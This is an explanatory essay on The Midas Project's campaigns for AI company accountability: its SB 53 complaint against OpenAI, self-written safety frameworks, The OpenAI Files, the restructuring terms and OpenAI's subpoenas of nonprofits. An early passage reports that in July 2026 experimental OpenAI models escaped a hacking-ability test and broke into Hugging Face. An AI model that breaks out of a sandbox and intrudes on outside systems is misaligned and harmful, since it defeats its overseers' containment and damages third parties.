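Johnston found the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. Companies can choose their own plan and change it when they like, as long as they follow it and are honest about it. Mowshowitz agreed that OpenAI appeared to have broken the law, but he pointed out that California would be punishing it for making a good commitment and being honest about not meeting it. A company with a vaguer framework would have had nothing to violate. He also thought that a fine of a few million dollars would not justify delaying such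 a model by even a day.

In February the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It has since sued OpenAI over a different event. In July 2026 experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attorney general announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena on 30 September and filed the suit on 16 November.

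California alleges that OpenAI engaged in unfair business practices and created a public nuisance, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The state wants court orders, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation of the unfair competition law. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified.

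The state's accusation resembles the one The Midas Project had made. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". But the state sued under laws older and broader than SB 53, and it does not appear to have brought an SB 53 case over GPT-5.3-Codex.

SB 53 would have been of little use after the July attack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law's reporting rules cover only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that they exclude safety evaluations like the one OpenAI was running. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that in August OpenAI asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or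 evaluation.

The February dispute was about safeguards for a skilled hacking model inside OpenAI, and five months later such models got out, which makes the complaint harder to dismiss as a quarrel over paperwork. The attack does not show that OpenAI broke the law in February, because it involved newer models whose safety filters OpenAI had deliberately switched off for the test.

### The turn to outside standards

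By the spring of 2026, The Midas Project no longer trusted frameworks that companies write for themselves. Gallagher concludes in the essay that a system of self-written rules "will converge on the weakest rules". She writes that the law sets few minimum standards for what a framework must contain, provides no independent check on whether a company followed its framework, and does not stop a company from weakening a commitment that has become inconvenient.

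Several leading AI companies have weakened their safety promises, but they have not all ended up at the same standard. Anthropic still scores far above xAI on the Future of Life Institute's safety index. The examples also come from a group that looks for broken promises, so they can't be used to estimate how often companies keep them.

The most common proposed reform is independent auditing, but Gallagher argues that this will achieve little if the standards are weak. An auditor who checked Anthropic against its compliance framework would probably pass the company, because it designed the framework to be easy to satisfy. She points instead to American accounting, where a nonprofit board of experts writes the rules that companies must follow and a federal regulator oversees the board. For AI, she cites a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who had answered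 the complaint about the deleted commitments. Under their plan, the government would decide what outcomes it wants, and licensed private bodies would compete to develop ways to achieve them.

The policy analyst Dean Ball has defended SB 53's lack of detail, arguing that AI is changing too fast for lawmakers to define the best standards. Gallagher accepts that lawmakers should not write the technical rules, and the Hadfield and Clark plan would leave those to specialists. But competition between private regulators could recreate the original problem if companies can choose the most lenient one. The plan would depend on the government withdrawing licences from regulators that lower their standards to attract business. Gallagher acknowledges that the federal government is moving in the opposite direction. In March 2026 the White House recommended overriding state AI laws, without proposing any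 federal requirements for safety frameworks or independent checks.

In 2024, The Midas Project asked Cognition to adopt the industry standard, but it now regards standards of that kind as part of the problem. This is a considerable change, though not a reversal, since Johnston already preferred regulation to voluntary policies. The new position is closer to that of the chicken campaigners, who relied on an outside certifier. The Midas Project wants the government to help create one for AI.

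## The OpenAI Files, the subpoenas and later investigations

In 2024, The Midas Project co-led a petition accusing OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission. The group set out to document that accusation in 2025, while OpenAI was trying to change its legal structure.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a commercial subsidiary to raise money, kept the nonprofit in charge and capped what investors could earn. In December 2024 it proposed to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must balance a public purpose against its shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would lose control of the business and run charitable projects in health care, education and science. OpenAI argued that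 it could not otherwise raise enough capital, and that a successful company would leave the nonprofit better funded.

The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is registered, oversee charities and could have challenged the plan in court. The Midas Project could therefore appeal to officials with the legal power to oppose the company, which it could not do in its campaign against Cognition. On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all, though it still planned to remove the caps.

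### What the Files contained

The Midas Project published *The OpenAI Files*, a website of more than 50 pages, on 18 June 2025 with the Tech Oversight Project, another watchdog group. Its four parts cover the restructuring, the integrity of chief executive Sam Altman, transparency and safety, and conflicts of interest. Johnston had been collecting material for about a year.

In its section on investor returns, The OpenAI Files compares OpenAI's 2019 structure with its December 2024 plan. The 2019 structure limited investors to 100 times their money, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. The 2024 plan was to issue "ordinary shares of stock", which have no such limit. The report also cites OpenAI's admission that investors had made their funding conditional on changes to the structure, and concludes that OpenAI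 was giving in to the kind of investor influence the original structure was supposed to prevent.

The facts here are hard to dispute because they come from OpenAI's own statements, but it is less clear how much the public stood to lose. One EA Forum reader calculated that if OpenAI was worth $3 billion in 2019, its first investors would already have reached the cap at its 2025 valuation of $300 billion, which would make the cap a real constraint. But forum readers also pointed out that OpenAI had changed the cap to rise by 20% a year without announcing it. At that rate the cap doubles about every four years, so OpenAI was removing a limit it had already weakened.

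Field wrote in *The ‘OpenAI Files’ will help you understand how Sam Altman’s company works* that The Verge and other outlets had already covered much of the material as separate stories. The OpenAI Files added charts, including best guesses at OpenAI's corporate structure and at Altman's investments in companies that do business with it. OpenAI had signed a letter of intent to buy $51 million of chips from one of those companies, the start-up Rain AI. The OpenAI Files also drew on confidential conversations with former employees.

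*The OpenAI Files* was more partisan than the "archival project" Johnston described to Field, one that left readers to draw their own conclusions. It describes the restructuring as "the final unmasking of a company that can no longer sustain its founding myth". In The Tech Oversight Project's press release for the launch, *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025), the group's director accused Altman of self-dealing and lying to board members. There is nothing wrong with making an accusation, but readers should judge it as one. OpenAI declined to comment, so it did not publicly identify any errors.

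Fortune (2025) also covered the launch. One blogger who had followed OpenAI closely wrote on LessWrong that a few of the complaints about Altman were new to him but did not change the overall picture. He recommended the site mainly to people who did not know the story, and thought the restructuring was in some ways the bigger issue.

### Seven questions

Nearly seven weeks later, The Midas Project helped organise an open letter to OpenAI. The group worked with EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 Californian philanthropic, labour and nonprofit groups, and Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the restructuring. The first signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the actor Stephen Fry and nine former OpenAI team members. The number of signatories later passed 10,000.

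According to Encode (2025), the letter asked seven questions:

- Would OpenAI still have a legal duty to put its charitable mission first?
- Would the nonprofit lose power?
- Did the nonprofit's board members stand to gain financially?
- What would happen to the profit caps?
- Would OpenAI commercialise AGI?
- Would it keep to its Charter, the principles it had published for pursuing its mission?
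- What did the nonprofit's operating agreement with its subsidiary contain?

Johnston said that he was trying to take OpenAI's leaders at their word and that it was time for them "to show the receipts".

This request was more modest than the one in June, when the two watchdogs had called on OpenAI to keep the caps and put its mission first. Answering was still risky, because OpenAI was negotiating with two attorneys general and defending a lawsuit from Elon Musk, a co-founder who now owns a rival AI company, and a frank answer could have helped any of them.

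### The October terms

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, after the attorneys general obtained 20 concessions in return for not objecting. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) compares the result with the original plan.

| Issue | December 2024 plan | October 2025 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Mission ahead of profit | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
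| Nonprofit's control | That of a minority shareholder | Appoints the company's directors and can halt a model's release |
| OpenAI's Charter | Not mentioned | Company adopts it as its principles |
| Nonprofit's say over AGI | None | No special right |
| Caps on investor returns | Not mentioned | Gone |
| Nonprofit's stake | Reportedly about $30 billion | $130 billion, or 26%, plus a right to more shares |

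The campaigners lost on the caps and on AGI but did better on control. The nonprofit had reportedly held about 2% of the business, plus a claim to profits above the caps. It exchanged that claim, which could have been worth an enormous amount or nothing, for about a quarter of a company then worth $500 billion. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* cites Zvi Mowshowitz's argument that the nonprofit's fair share would have been more than half.

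Not For Private Gain could not say whether the exchange was fair, because OpenAI had disclosed neither the details of the existing caps nor how many extra shares the nonprofit might receive. The August letter had asked about the caps directly. OpenAI had accepted limits on its power that the attorneys general could enforce, but it still withheld information the public had requested.

All but one of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board, so they would often have to overrule themselves to use the nonprofit's new powers. In an update, Not For Private Gain (2026) reported early warning signs that the nonprofit was not exercising the intended level of oversight, though much of the relevant information was not public. Tyler Whitmer, one of the campaign's authors, had called the terms much better than the December plan, but "in some sense a catastrophe" compared with what OpenAI's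 founders had promised.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from public pressure. OpenAI backed down on nonprofit control six weeks before the Files and three months before the August letter, so neither can have caused that decision. Not For Private Gain's April letter to the attorneys general may have helped. An investor who spoke to The Information pointed instead to the scrutiny from Musk's lawsuit.

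The detailed concessions came later, and the campaigners think they deserve some credit for them. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a podcast interview with Whitmer, has a section titled "Scrappy resistance probably worked". In its statement, Not For Private Gain thanked the signatories of its April letter, former OpenAI employees, the EyesOnOpenAI coalition and other advocates, and cited the Files and the August letter in footnotes. The campaigners had worked for this outcome, so one would expect them to think their work mattered.

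A lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office described the Charter as "one of the key concessions that we got". The letter had asked about the Charter too, but the attorneys general could have thought of it themselves, since it was OpenAI's best-known statement of principles. The Midas Project probably made the issue harder to ignore, but there is little evidence that it changed a particular term.

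### The subpoenas

On the evening of 19 August 2025, fifteen days after the letter, a man came to Johnston's home with legal documents from OpenAI. Johnston was travelling and heard about it from his roommate. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that he then received two 15-page subpoenas (legal demands for evidence) by email, one for The Midas Project and one for him personally. OpenAI had issued them as part of its defence against Musk's lawsuit.

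OpenAI asked whether Musk had funded the group. It also asked for the name of every other donor, the date and amount of each donation, and all documents and communications about OpenAI's governance and structure. This request would have covered the confidential conversations behind the Files and private information about people who had signed the letter. In a later interview quoted by Futurism, Johnston said OpenAI wanted to know which former OpenAI staff his group had talked to and what the group had told them. The Decoder reports that the demand also covered his communications with journalists.

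Johnston denied that Musk funded the group and said he would not have minded being asked. He told Field that Musk would have to be "very thrifty" if he were funding it, as its public tax filing showed income of less than $75,000 for the previous year.

OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits, including Encode, the Future of Life Institute and the San Francisco Foundation. It asked Encode for its documents on SB 53, the California safety law that Encode had helped pass. It reportedly asked Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology about two other California bills, one of which might have blocked OpenAI's restructuring.

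Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas, saying that Musk was trying to damage OpenAI for his own financial benefit and that Encode had joined the dispute by filing a brief against the restructuring. He added that the other groups also seemed to oppose the restructuring and could in theory have had Musk's backing. In *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*, Krietzberg (2025) writes that Kwon presented the subpoenas as routine fact-finding.

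Kwon's explanation would justify asking each group about Musk, but it does not explain why OpenAI needed Encode's lobbying records or all of Johnston's documents on OpenAI's governance. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that it was "really hard" to see how even Musk's funding was relevant, and that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the nonprofits' legal fees. The San Francisco Foundation had told OpenAI in a meeting months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk.

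In August, a judge who had let OpenAI seek evidence about Musk's plans for the company said the court was reconsidering after seeing how much OpenAI was trying to obtain. Koenig (2025) reports in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* that on 29 August a magistrate judge blocked further requests about Musk's $97.4 billion offer to buy OpenAI and any role Meta had played in it. The ruling postponed that line of inquiry but did not settle what Johnston had to give OpenAI. Lawyers told him that the requests were unreasonable and that he did not have to produce everything, and by October he had avoided doing so.

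He then tried to buy insurance against legal costs, but every insurer he approached refused. At least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. "It kind of made us uninsurable," he told Field, "and that's another way of constraining speech."

Johnston had suggested in 2024 that AI companies did not take small campaigns seriously, but OpenAI was now clearly paying attention to his. The subpoena arrived two weeks after a letter with famous signatories, and OpenAI's questions about legislation suggest that it worried about its critics' influence. Still, the subpoena is weak evidence that the campaign had hurt the company. OpenAI sent similar demands to a large foundation and to a policy group with three staff, and by Kwon's account it chose them because they had opposed the restructuring, not because they had done it any particular harm.

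The burden on the nonprofits is much better documented. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said that finding lawyers who worked for free saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Tens of thousands would have been a large part of The Midas Project's annual income. Johnston's 2024 argument was about raising a company's costs, and he had said less about how a company can raise a campaigner's costs while spending little itself.

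The subpoenas did some damage to OpenAI's reputation. Joshua Achiam, who led its mission alignment team, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great", while acknowledging that he might be risking his career. In *OpenAI #15*, Mowshowitz conceded that lawyers often escalate unless someone restrains them, and thought an apology would have limited the damage. Kwon kept defending the requests instead. The publicity did not entirely help the critics. An official at the San Francisco Foundation complained that the story had become the subpoenas rather than the restructuring. The subpoena did not silence Johnston, who accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 six months after he was served.

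### Looking for hidden influence

By then The Midas Project was also using its newsletter, Model Republic, to investigate political influence. *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (Johnston, 2026) examined suspiciously similar posts by more than a dozen conservative influencers, including Laura Loomer and Brad Parscale. The posts all opposed the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill to keep advanced AI chips out of China.

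The posts themselves are documented, but Johnston inferred from their similarities that someone might have coordinated them. He raised payment only as a question in his headline. Near-identical wording is decent evidence of a common source, but influencers also copy one another without being paid.

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a type of American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it does not coordinate its spending with candidates. Technology investors and AI firms support it, and The Decoder reports that it had raised more than $100 million to fight AI regulation. This makes it an obvious possible source of money for the influencers' posts, but the similarity between the posts cannot show that it paid for them, and chipmakers had a more direct reason to oppose a bill about chip exports. The PAC defends its work as a response to a "vast force out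 there that's looking to slow down AI deployment", which explains why it spends money on politics but does not establish whether any of that money reached influencers.

Kwon had reasoned similarly about Johnston when he saw several groups taking the same side as Musk and suspected that Musk was behind them. Johnston had somewhat better grounds, since shared wording is more unusual than a shared opinion, but he had no power to demand anyone's bank records. He could only publish the pattern and hope that someone who knew more would come forward.

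Cognition could have ended the campaign against it by publishing a safety policy, but nobody can end an investigation into anonymous influence by agreeing to a demand, because the investigator first has to find out who is responsible. These investigations are also aimed at a different audience, voters and lawmakers, who may trust an argument less once they know who paid for it. They suit an organisation that has come to rely more on regulation, but the evidence is much harder to find, because a secret payment may leave no public trace, whereas anyone can see from a company's website that a safety policy is missing.
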